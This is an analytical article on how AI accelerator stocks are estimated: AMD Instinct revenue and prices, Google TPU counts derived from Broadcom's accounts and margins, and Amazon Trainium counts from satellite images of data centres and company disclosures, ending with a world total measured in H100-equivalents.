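Epoch AI had no annual Instinct total for 2025 and could no longer assume a steady rise. In April 2025, new US export rules stopped sales of the MI308, a version of the MI300X that AMD had designed for China. Demand for another new model, the MI325X, was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct's share of the segment fell from about half at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered when the MI350 series arrived.

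AMD's Data Center revenue in the third quarter was $4.34 billion. If Instinct made up 40 to 53% of that, it brought in between $1.74 billion and $2.30 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of an MI350X at $22,000 to $25,000, so if every Instinct chip sold was an MI350X, AMD would have shipped between 70,000 (the low revenue at the high price) and 105,000 (the high revenue at the low price). Most of that range comes from the uncertainty in Instinct's revenue. Epoch AI also gives a different share for the same quarter, 35 to 50%, which would mean 61,000 to 99,000 chips.

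AMD also sold other Instinct models that quarter. If the MI325X, which cost perhaps $15,000, accounted for a fifth of the revenue, the total number of chips would be about 11% higher than if every chip were an MI350X. Sales of the MI355X, a more expensive version of the MI350X, would lower the count.

AMD occasionally discloses more. It reported no MI308 sales to China in the third quarter and about $390 million in the fourth, out of $5.4 billion for the whole segment. At MI300X prices, that is 26,000 to 39,000 chips, or more if AMD charged less for the downgraded version. Epoch AI had doubted whether the MI308 ever shipped in volume. The $390 million sets a minimum for Instinct revenue that quarter, but it is only 7% of segment revenue, so it does little to show how much of the rest came from Instinct.

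### AMD in 2026

AMD (2026) reported that its Data Center revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but did not give a unit count. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) cites Visible Alpha, a service that collects analysts' estimates, for a count of 159,000 accelerators shipped at an average price of $18,561. Of the segment's $6.7 billion, $2.8 billion came from accelerators and $3.9 billion from servers.

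Those figures are slightly inconsistent, because 159,000 chips at $18,561 each would bring in $2.95 billion. The price is also below Epoch AI's range of $22,000 to $25,000 per chip, at which revenue of $2.8 billion would mean only 112,000 to 127,000 accelerators. Some of the gap may come from older, cheaper models. Epoch AI's range may also be too high for the largest buyers, since it relies on press reports of a $25,000 price and Microsoft had paid close to the bottom of the range for the previous generation. If the average price had also been $18,561 in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate for that quarter would rise to between 94,000 and 124,000 chips.

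Visible Alpha's split supports Epoch AI's revenue estimates for 2025. Sharma reports that accelerator revenue grew by 209% in a year, which implies about $0.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

AMD's comments limit how much of its data center revenue in the third quarter of 2026 could have come from Instinct accelerators. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's server sales more than doubled from a year earlier. Because the whole segment grew by 97%, accelerator revenue must have grown by less than that. Epoch AI puts Instinct revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $1.74 billion to $2.30 billion, so the upper limit a year later is between $3.4 billion and $4.5 billion. A Korean news report, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), adds that Instinct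 revenue set a record, so it was probably above the previous quarter's $2.8 billion.

If AMD's average price was between $18,561 and $25,000, revenue of $2.8 billion to $4.5 billion means roughly 110,000 to 240,000 chips. The range is wide even though AMD's segment revenue is known almost exactly, and it will be hard to narrow. During the quarter, AMD began volume shipments of a new accelerator, the MI455X, which it sells in a rack called Helios that also contains AMD's own server processors and networking. Analysts don't yet know what a Helios rack costs per accelerator, or how much of that money AMD will attribute to Instinct. Nvidia's NVL72 posed the same problem, but Nvidia reported compute and networking revenue separately when that rack first went on sale.

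### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns it into a manufacturable design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but that figure also includes networking chips and custom accelerators for other customers, so Epoch AI has to subtract both to isolate TPU revenue.

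Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that XPUs make up about 65 to 70% of this, so XPU revenue was about $7.9 billion to $8.5 billion. Besides Google, the only big XPU customer that year was Meta, which spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The Google figure may be slightly higher, because some of Meta's spending could have been on networking.

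In the 2025 fiscal year, Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, and a 65% share for XPUs gives $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's part in three ways:

- Google's capital spending rose by about 75%. If its spending on TPUs grew at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion.
- Analysts estimate that Google accounts for about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, or roughly $12 billion. HSBC expected 78% for 2026, when Broadcom would be supplying more customers, which suggests at least 85% for 2025.
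- Other analysts' models of Google's spending with Broadcom give $11 billion to $13 billion.

The top of these ranges is unlikely, since $13 billion would leave nothing for Meta or anyone else. The capital spending method is the weakest of the three, because Google's mix of spending on buildings, networking and chips can change from year to year. But the estimates are close together, and an error of $1 billion in $12 billion changes the number of chips by only about 8%. The price per chip is much less certain.

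### What Google pays for a TPU

TPUs have no list price, and Google doesn't publish what it pays. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's production cost and then adds Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)**

At a margin of 60%, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

The production cost has four parts. The first is the logic die, whose cost Epoch AI calculates from the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, each of the 42 good dies costs about $476. A larger die costs more because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. The second part is high-bandwidth memory, at the reported price for each memory generation. The third is TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's packaging revenue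 and capacity. The last covers power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing. Epoch AI leaves out networking because Broadcom counts it separately from XPUs.

Production costs for the TPU v7, which Google calls Ironwood, add up to between $4,600 and $5,500. At the midpoint of about $5,050, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,100 and a 65% margin gives $14,400. Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000 corresponds to a margin of about 58%. The margin affects the price more than the production cost does, since going from the lowest to the highest production cost would change the price by only 20%.

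The evidence on margins comes mostly from hints on earnings calls. In early 2024, Tan said that custom chips could command margins similar to Broadcom's overall gross margin, which was then about 75%. Broadcom's comments in 2025 suggested a margin below the company average and probably below the average for its chip business, which was in the mid-to-high 60s. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On a call in early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45 to 50%. Epoch AI uses 50 to 65% for the years since 2023.

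That range may be getting out of date. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that a growing share of lower-margin XPUs was pulling down Broadcom's overall margin. If an analyst assumed a 60% margin when the true figure was 50%, the estimated price would be 25% too high and the chip count 20% too low.

CRN also reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, though a memory shortage can delay their use of Broadcom's products. This probably refers to the ordinary memory in the servers around the chips. If it included high-bandwidth memory, part of the production cost that Epoch AI estimates would not pass through Broadcom's accounts, and Google would be getting more TPUs for the same Broadcom revenue than the model estimates.

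Outside estimates mostly support Epoch AI's prices:

| TPU | Production cost | Epoch AI's central price | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000 |

One semiconductor research firm supplied the estimates for the three older chips and the $8,000 figure for the v7. The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. If the $8,000 figure and Epoch AI's cost estimate were both correct, Broadcom's margin on the v7 would be about 37%, well below the range that Tan rejected. The higher prices are therefore more plausible. The choice matters because Google would get 50% more v7s for the same money at $8,000 than at $12,000.

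### How the product mix changes the count

TPU prices vary so much by version that the same spending could buy very different numbers of chips. For example, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each, or 1 million v7 chips at $12,000 each.

The difference in computing power is much smaller. Google rates the v6e at about 1,840 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.93 H100e, compared with 2.3 H100e for the v7. The 2.9 million v6e chips equal about 2.7 million H100e, and the 1 million v7s about 2.3 million. A forecaster who assumed every chip was one model when all were the other would get the chip count wrong by a factor of 2.9, but the H100e total by less than 20%.

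This method works only because the v6e and v7 offer similar computing power per dollar. The older v5e costs $2,700 and provides about 0.2 H100e, so $12 billion would buy 4.4 million of them, or less than 900,000 H100e. Confusing the v5e with the v6e changes the chip count by about half and the computing power by a factor of three.

Epoch AI infers the mix mainly from the timing of each generation. It understands from industry experts that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one chip to the next, whereas Nvidia and AMD make two generations side by side for several quarters. Google runs two such sequences in parallel, one of cheaper chips mainly for inference and one of larger chips for training. Production also starts before Google announces a chip. Volume output of the v5e began several months before Google previewed it to customers in August 2023, so using announcement dates would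 place every switch too late.

Because these switches are sudden, a small error in timing can have a large effect. Google spent about $1.8 billion a quarter with Broadcom in 2024. One quarter's spending would have bought about 130,000 H100e if it had all gone to v5e chips, or about 410,000 if it had all gone to v6e chips.

For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates each version's share of the chips produced, so it divides revenue by an average price weighted by units. For Nvidia and AMD, it uses shares of revenue, which require a different calculation. If half the TPUs in a quarter were v6e and half v7, the average price would be $8,050, and $3.5 billion would buy about 435,000 chips. If half the revenue came from each, the same $3.5 billion would buy about 573,000. An analyst who didn't check whether a "50% share" in a news report referred to chips or revenue could be wrong by nearly a third.

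### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its TPU model after comments from experts. According to its Changelog, the model now assumes faster switches between generations, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominant from early 2025, followed by the v7 from the third quarter. Epoch AI also lowered its estimates of Broadcom's margins, cutting the top of the range for the years since 2023 from 70% to 65%.

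The new model gives 5.28% more TPUs, 2.73% higher total cost and 36% more computing power. The number of chips barely changed because lower margins make each TPU cheaper, while newer generations cost more. Computing power rose so much because spending shifted from the v5e to the v6e, which provides about three times as much per dollar.

No new disclosure from Google or Broadcom prompted the revision, and Google has never published a total to check it against. Epoch AI says it is confident about the direction of its production mix but very uncertain about the individual estimates. The estimated number of TPUs depends mainly on Broadcom's revenue and margins, while their estimated computing power depends heavily on what a few experts told Epoch AI about production dates. This uncertainty also affects comparisons between companies, because Epoch AI ranks Google as the largest holder of AI computing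 power at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and attributes that lead to TPUs.

### TPU shipments in 2026

Broadcom's AI business has grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports AI semiconductor revenue of $8.4 billion for the quarter that ended in early February. CRN reports $16.7 billion for the quarter to August 2, about 50% more than in the previous quarter, with XPUs making up 73% of the total. XPU revenue for that quarter was therefore $12.2 billion, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2025.

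*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Its growth rates imply about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter, and a rise in average computing power per TPU from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. The second-quarter average is a little below the v7's 2.3, possibly because some v6e chips were still shipping. The third-quarter average is above 2.3, so some of the chips were probably more powerful than the v7. CRN reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next generation, the TPU 8i, in the quarter ending in August.

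Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check on the estimate of 800,000 TPUs. When Somala and You published it in early November, Broadcom's latest reported quarter was the one that ended on August 2. If TPUs made up 85% of its XPU revenue in that quarter, 800,000 of them would have sold for about $13,000 each, close to Epoch AI's price for the v7. If the estimate instead covers July to September, the relevant revenue is higher, because Broadcom was forecasting $21.7 billion of AI revenue for its next quarter. The price would then be about $15,500. That is too high for a v7 alone, but possible if the 8i is considerably more expensive or if some of the revenue came from more than bare chips.

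The 85% is a guess, because Google is no longer Broadcom's only large XPU customer. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* also lists a multi-generation agreement with Meta and two more customers whose shipments were due to begin in late 2026. If an analyst attributed too much of the XPU revenue to Google, these companies' chips would be counted as TPUs. Even if the analyst separated them correctly, Epoch AI's total would leave them out, since it doesn't include accelerators designed by Meta or OpenAI.

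The same figures can test forecasts for the whole year. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that expected TPU production in 2026 had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. If shipments in the first and last quarters were in line with Broadcom's AI revenue, Broadcom would ship about 2.7 million TPUs over the year. Reaching 4 million would take more than 2 million in the last quarter alone, so the higher forecast looks too optimistic, unless it includes chips still at the factory or made by another supplier.

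### Complete racks for Anthropic

Epoch AI's model assumes that Broadcom sells TPU modules to Google. In 2026 Broadcom also started supplying them to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan had named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order. The order was for complete racks, which include networking, power supplies, cooling and the rack structure as well as the chips.

Dividing $10 billion by the v7's $12,000 gives about 830,000 chips. If the rack doubled the price per chip, the order would contain about 415,000. Broadcom hasn't published a price per rack, but its financing for Anthropic suggests that the difference could be even larger. CRN reports that Broadcom arranged $35 billion for a one-gigawatt installation of TPUs at Anthropic. According to Peddie, a million TPUs need slightly more than one gigawatt, so the installation would hold at most about a million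 TPUs, at $35,000 or more each. Some of that money may pay for things other than Broadcom's hardware. But an analyst who saw $35 billion of revenue and divided it by $12,000 would count 2.9 million chips, about three times the most the installation could hold.

The problem may be temporary. TMTPost's *博通 AVGO*, a Chinese analysis from July 2026, reports that Anthropic's order had changed from complete machines to XPUs alone. If so, Broadcom's revenue per chip would fall back towards the price in Epoch AI's model, and an analyst would need to know when the change took effect.

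Leases also complicate the timing. According to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*, Anthropic has disclosed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. If Broadcom records some of this income gradually, it will record revenue years after delivering the chips, so dividing revenue by a price per chip will count too few chips at first and too many later. If it records the whole value on delivery, the method still works, but the revenue will include interest and other costs unrelated to the number of chips.

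Google now also sells TPUs outside its cloud business. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these sales, including related products, will reach $12 billion in 2026. They give analysts new evidence, but most of the chips will already have been counted when Google bought them, so adding Google's sales to Broadcom's would count them twice. Trading Center's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, builds up an inventory of TPU systems against signed contracts and receives the cash when it delivers them. Broadcom can therefore count a TPU as shipped while it is still in Google's inventory.

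### TPUs that Broadcom doesn't sell

Google has split its eighth-generation chips between two suppliers. Broadcom works on the 8i, designed mainly for inference, and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek works on the 8t, designed mainly for training. Broadcom's accounts don't include the 8t, so a method that starts from them will miss all of these chips, even if its estimates of margins and product mix are accurate.

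The omission was probably small in 2026. The analyst newsletter fundaai projected that 400,000 of the MediaTek chips would ship that year, most of them in the last quarter, after a failure at the final design stage had delayed the chip by several months. That would be half as many as Broadcom shipped in the third quarter. Adding them to the roughly 2.7 million from Broadcom gives about 3.1 million TPUs for the year.

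An analyst could try to repeat the calculation with MediaTek's accounts, but would need new assumptions. MediaTek makes much of its money from phone chips, and its revenue per TPU may differ from Broadcom's because its margin may be very different and it may not buy the same components on Google's behalf. Estimates based on factory capacity avoid this problem, because TSMC has to make the dies whichever company places the order.

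MediaTek's role will matter much more from 2027. udn's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, a Taiwanese news report, cites analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast that MediaTek will supply 45 to 50% of the TPUs shipped in 2027. If he is right, a count based on Broadcom's accounts alone would include only about half of them.

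## How are Amazon's Trainium chips counted?

Amazon designs its Trainium accelerators through a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and installs them in its own data centres. It has only ever rented them to customers, through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so researchers can't count the chips by dividing sales revenue by price. Supplier accounts don't help much either. Amazon hires Marvell and Alchip for part of the design work, but Epoch AI notes that they reportedly earn far less from it than Broadcom earns from TPUs.

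Amazon also published no total for Trainium chips until February 2026, so Epoch AI estimated how many were at two large sites and scaled that up to Amazon's whole fleet. Its first estimate was about 80% too high.

### From satellite images to a number of chips

The larger site, near New Carlisle, Indiana, is the main campus of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes a 1,200-acre site with 30 planned buildings that will eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts.

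Satellite images show when workers clear the land, when a building gets its roof and when generators appear beside it, but not what is inside. Epoch AI therefore estimates a site's power and works out how many chips that power could run. At most data centres, it can estimate power by counting the fans on the outdoor cooling units, because the heat they remove indicates how much electricity the computers draw. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. SemiAnalysis describes them as identical to the air-cooled AWS data centres of five years earlier.

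Permits can fill part of the gap. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the documents often give the generators' number and capacity. Companies usually install enough to cover the site's peak load, though some of the largest AI sites now have much less.

Epoch AI then converts power into chips:

**chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)**

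IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The factor of 1.74 accounts for the CPUs, memory, networking and other equipment around each accelerator. Epoch AI took it from the specifications of an Nvidia rack, so it may not apply to Amazon's servers. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle imply that a Trainium2 draws about 500 watts, or 870 watts including the extra equipment. At that rate, the 626 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for December 2025 would power about 720,000 chips.

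Company statements provide a check. In October 2025, the head of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) matches this to the seven buildings that it believed were operating by then. Those seven would hold about 455,000 chips at its rate of roughly 65,000 per building. Its later estimates add buildings as they appear to be ready:

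| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |

Most of these dates are inferences. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. That rule gave June 2026 for buildings 17 and 18, but the cooling units beside them were still unfinished, so Epoch AI added four months.

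Epoch AI found the second site after the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi. It searched satellite images of Madison County for cleared land and recognised buildings like the ones in Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026), five buildings have been in operation there since June 2025, with 284 megawatts of IT power and 214,000 H100e, or about 320,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI labels Anthropic's use of the site as speculative.

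Estimated dates for unfinished buildings can change by more than a year. One Epoch AI dataset lists Madison at about 510,000 H100e by September 2026, but Epoch AI's page for the site gives March 2028 for the same capacity. Epoch AI updated that page in July, after a new image showed only two more finished roofs.

### From two sites to the whole fleet

An analyst can't count a company's chips by adding up known sites, because many sites are small or obscure. Epoch AI estimates that its directory of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. For Amazon, it scaled up from the two sites instead:

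**all Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2**

SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025 was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Most of that early capacity predated the two sites, so they could hold at most about 85% of Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI used a range of 70 to 85% for the sites' share.

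Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 was 60 to 90%. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed much more than Amazon itself did. Amazon had said that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, when Project Rainier was starting up. If Rainier had brought in all of that growth, it would have accounted for 60% of the quarter's Trainium2 revenue, since 1.5 is 60% of 2.5.

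The two sites had about 714,000 and 320,000 chips at the end of 2025, or about 1,034,000 together. Dividing that total by both of the highest shares, 85% and 90%, gives 1.35 million chips. Dividing it by both of the lowest, 70% and 60%, gives 2.5 million. The middle values give 1.8 million.

The site counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals were 500,000 to 1 million chips for New Carlisle and 190,000 to 540,000 for Madison. If every input erred as far as possible in the same direction, the total could be as low as 900,000 or as high as 3.7 million. Epoch AI's published Monte Carlo model gives a narrower 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, with a central estimate of 1.9 million.

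### Why the first estimate was too high

Epoch AI published its first estimate, about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, in early January 2026. On 5 February, Amazon said in its quarterly results that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million on 23 March and stopped inferring the total from Project Rainier, according to its changelog.

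Epoch AI's current model gives 1.9 million, so its inputs have evidently changed since January. That makes it less impressive that the interval includes 1.4 million. With the current site counts, the total is 2.5 million only if both shares are at the bottom of their ranges.

If the site counts were right, the two sites held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, while the middle of Epoch AI's assumptions implied 58%. Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips and the sites' share of Anthropic's chips would then both have to be near the top of their ranges. Later evidence suggests that the count of Anthropic's chips was the bigger problem. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, about 70% of the 1.4 million total and well inside the 60 to 90% that Epoch AI had assumed. But Epoch AI's model, using the middle of the range for the sites' share, implied that Anthropic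 already had about 1.3 million by the end of 2025. By April, after five more buildings at New Carlisle had started up, the two sites alone should have held about 1.36 million.

Treating Madison as Anthropic's may have been a mistake. Without it, New Carlisle's 714,000 chips and the same middle shares give about 920,000 chips for Anthropic and 1.2 million for Amazon's whole fleet, which is much closer to Amazon's figure.

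Another was to assume that finished buildings were full. Converge Digest's summary of Amazon's February results put 500,000 or more chips in Project Rainier, and in April Amazon still described the cluster as having nearly half a million. Both may repeat the figure from October. But if New Carlisle had only 500,000 chips at the end of 2025, the two sites held 820,000, and the middle shares give a fleet of 1.4 million.

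Epoch AI's own delivery estimates also suggest that it counted some buildings too early. It estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, or 750,000 in total. It also estimates that New Carlisle and Madison were already running 750,000 by the middle of 2025. That would leave no Trainium2 chips for Amazon's own services or for the capacity that Anthropic was using elsewhere. The delivery estimates are rough, since they come from a SemiAnalysis chart of how fast production grew. But chips leave the factory before they reach a data centre, so correcting for that delay would make the conflict worse.

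### What "landed" may mean

Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying the company had landed "over 1.4 million" chips. Amazon would probably have said 1.5 million if it had that many, so rounding matters little. The figure is much better evidence than any estimate, but Epoch AI still had to interpret it.

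The larger uncertainties are whether "landed" means delivered or operating, and which date the figure describes. Amazon gave the figure outside the financial tables, so it probably describes 5 February rather than the end of December. If it counts chips delivered by 5 February, Amazon had fewer at the end of 2025, about 1.27 million assuming deliveries continued at the rate of the second half of that year, about 3,500 a day.

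If "landed" means operating, as "fully subscribed" suggests, Amazon had received more chips than it counted. Epoch AI's work on data centres assumes that a chip starts operating about a quarter after its sale. On that assumption, Amazon would have received 1.4 million chips by early November and about 1.6 million by the end of December. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025, because the two delays work in opposite directions, and suggested an error of about 10%. If the delay averages a full quarter, the true figure is slightly outside that range.

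### Older and newer Amazon chips

Before Trainium2, Amazon made the first Trainium and an inference chip called Inferentia. The evidence on both is poor. A SemiAnalysis chart shows their 2024 production at about 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, which would be about 200,000 chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. If 300,000 of those were Trainium2, the other million were older chips, five times the SemiAnalysis figure.

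Omdia's breakdown is unknown, so Omdia might have assumed far more Trainium2 chips in 2024. Amazon's disclosure limits how many there could have been, because a large number for 2024 would leave few for 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimated that production was four times as high in 2025 as in 2024.

This disagreement affects the number of chips much more than the computing power. The older chips have only about 30% of a Trainium2's performance on paper, so a million of them equal about 200,000 H100e, and 200,000 of them equal about 40,000 H100e. Adding them to the Trainium2 chips would bring Amazon's total to between 1.6 million and 2.4 million accelerators, a difference of 50%, but only to between about 970,000 and 1.13 million H100e.

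Trainium3 chips, by contrast, are powerful, but few had arrived by the end of 2025. Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its 2025 total and acknowledged that the total might therefore be too low. Amazon later said that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026", so the omission was probably small.

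### What Amazon disclosed later in 2026

Amazon's later statements are mostly about revenue, which is hard to convert into chip counts. In February 2026, according to GeekWire, it disclosed revenue for its own data-centre chips for the first time, at an annual rate of more than $10 billion. The figure combined Trainium with Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. A quarter later, Amazon said its chips business had grown by nearly 40% in three months to more than $20 billion a year. Growth of 40% from $10 billion would give only $14 billion, so either the first figure was well above $10 billion or the second covers more products.

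In the same quarter, Amazon said AWS's total AI revenue was more than $15 billion a year, including rentals of Nvidia chips. Trainium's part of the $20 billion was therefore probably well below $15 billion. Even an exact figure would be hard to use for counting chips, because Amazon earns rent on each chip for five or six years, and rental revenue depends on the size of the whole working fleet, how busy it is and what customers pay per hour.

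Jassy also estimated that the business would have annual revenue of about $50 billion if it sold the chips it produced in 2026, including to AWS. That is closer to the figures analysts use for Nvidia, but it again includes Graviton, and Amazon gave no prices. If half of that revenue came from Trainium, it would mean 2.5 million chips a year at $10,000 each, or 1.25 million at $20,000. Amazon's $225 billion of Trainium revenue commitments is even less useful for counting the stock, because it covers many years of future use. Anthropic's commitment of more than $100 billion to AWS, for example, runs for ten years.

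Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that the annual rate for the chips business passed $25 billion by July. Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) reports that Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 6,200 a day and 560,000 a quarter. Some of these are Nvidia GPUs. TechRadar's *Amazon and Nvidia are dramatically expanding their AI partnership* reports that AWS had committed to more than a million Nvidia GPUs and planned to add 2 million more in 2027 and 2028. In the second half of 2025, a Trainium2 chip was arriving about every 24 seconds. If Trainium were still arriving at that rate, it would make up nearly 60% of the installations, but Amazon hasn't said what the share is.

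The best current figure for Trainium2 alone is about 1.4 million chips at the end of 2025, or 930,000 H100e. Amazon has clearly added many since. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle rose by about 350,000 H100e, and a new Amazon site at Ridgeland, Mississippi, added about 170,000. If all of these were new Trainium chips, Amazon had about 1.45 million H100e by October. If the 1.4 million chips already included those for the five New Carlisle buildings that opened in March, the total was about 1.2 million H100e. Neither total includes chips that Amazon added elsewhere, and both depend on the building-by-building method, which gave overestimates in 2025.

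These totals are harder to convert into chips than they were a year earlier because the mix of chips has changed. The last two buildings at New Carlisle provide about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 in the first 16. Epoch AI uses the higher ratio for later buildings, which it assumes will contain Trainium3. Its October estimate therefore probably includes some Trainium3, although it describes the site as using Trainium2. Converting all 818,000 H100e at 1.5 Trainium2 chips each would overcount the chips there.

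Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt of new Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity during 2026. At New Carlisle's ratios, a full gigawatt would add 750,000 to 1.05 million H100e and bring Amazon's total to between 1.7 million and 2 million by the end of the year. The additions at New Carlisle and Ridgeland by October totaled only about 600 megawatts, so reaching that total would require faster growth in the final quarter or large sites that Epoch AI doesn't track.

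Trainium chips should become easier to count after 2027. Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to start selling them to other companies for their own data centres late that year. Amazon would record the revenue when a chip left its inventory, so analysts could divide that revenue by a price per chip, as they do for Nvidia. They would still have to estimate the chips that Amazon keeps. TSMC gives each chip designer a limited allocation, and Jassy said Amazon would probably decide each year how much of its allocation to sell.

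## How large is the world stock now, and how uncertain is the figure?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought accelerators equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The total reached about 31 million by the middle of 2026 and has probably now passed 40 million. Nvidia chips provided about two thirds of the computing power.

### The published totals

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave roughly 20 million for the end of 2025. Only part of the increase came from new chips. Epoch AI's late-January dataset adds up to 18.1 million H100e. It already included the higher estimate for TPUs but still had the old Trainium2 count. Replacing that count with Amazon's own figure removes about 700,000 H100e.

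The dataset also stopped before the end of the year, with Nvidia's figures ending on 26 October and Google's on 2 November. If both companies kept selling at October's pace through December, and AMD repeated its third quarter, the three companies sold another 2.6 million H100e, bringing the total to about 20 million.

The same steps give a breakdown by maker for the end of 2025:

| Maker | Chips | Computing power | Share of computing power |
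|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.2 million | 13.2 million H100e | 66% |
| Google | 6.2 million | 3.7 million H100e | 18% |
| AMD | 0.9 million | 1.2 million H100e | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.6–2.4 million | 1.0–1.1 million H100e | 5% |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 0.7 million H100e | 4% |
| Cambricon | 0.14 million | 0.04 million H100e | 0.2% |

Google made 30% of the chips but only 18% of the computing power, because most of its TPUs were small. The table probably understates Google slightly, since Broadcom's sales were rising in late 2025.

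The number of chips, about 21 million, is almost the same as the number of H100e, but this is a coincidence. At the end of 2025, the TPUs, Trainiums and H20s, most of which are weaker than an H100, offset the Blackwells, which each count as about 2.5 H100e. The similarity has led to some confusion in the press. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, wrote in August 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips "today", which is close to the number sold by the end of 2025, eight months earlier. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* described the AI Index's total of 17.1 million H100e as 17.1 million GPUs. Mistakes like these will matter more as the average chip gets more powerful.

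No one appears to have published a total for 2026, but Li's growth figure allows an estimate. Epoch AI's dataset, after a correction to its Trainium data, gives about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. According to Li, peak 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6 over the next year, which implies about 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

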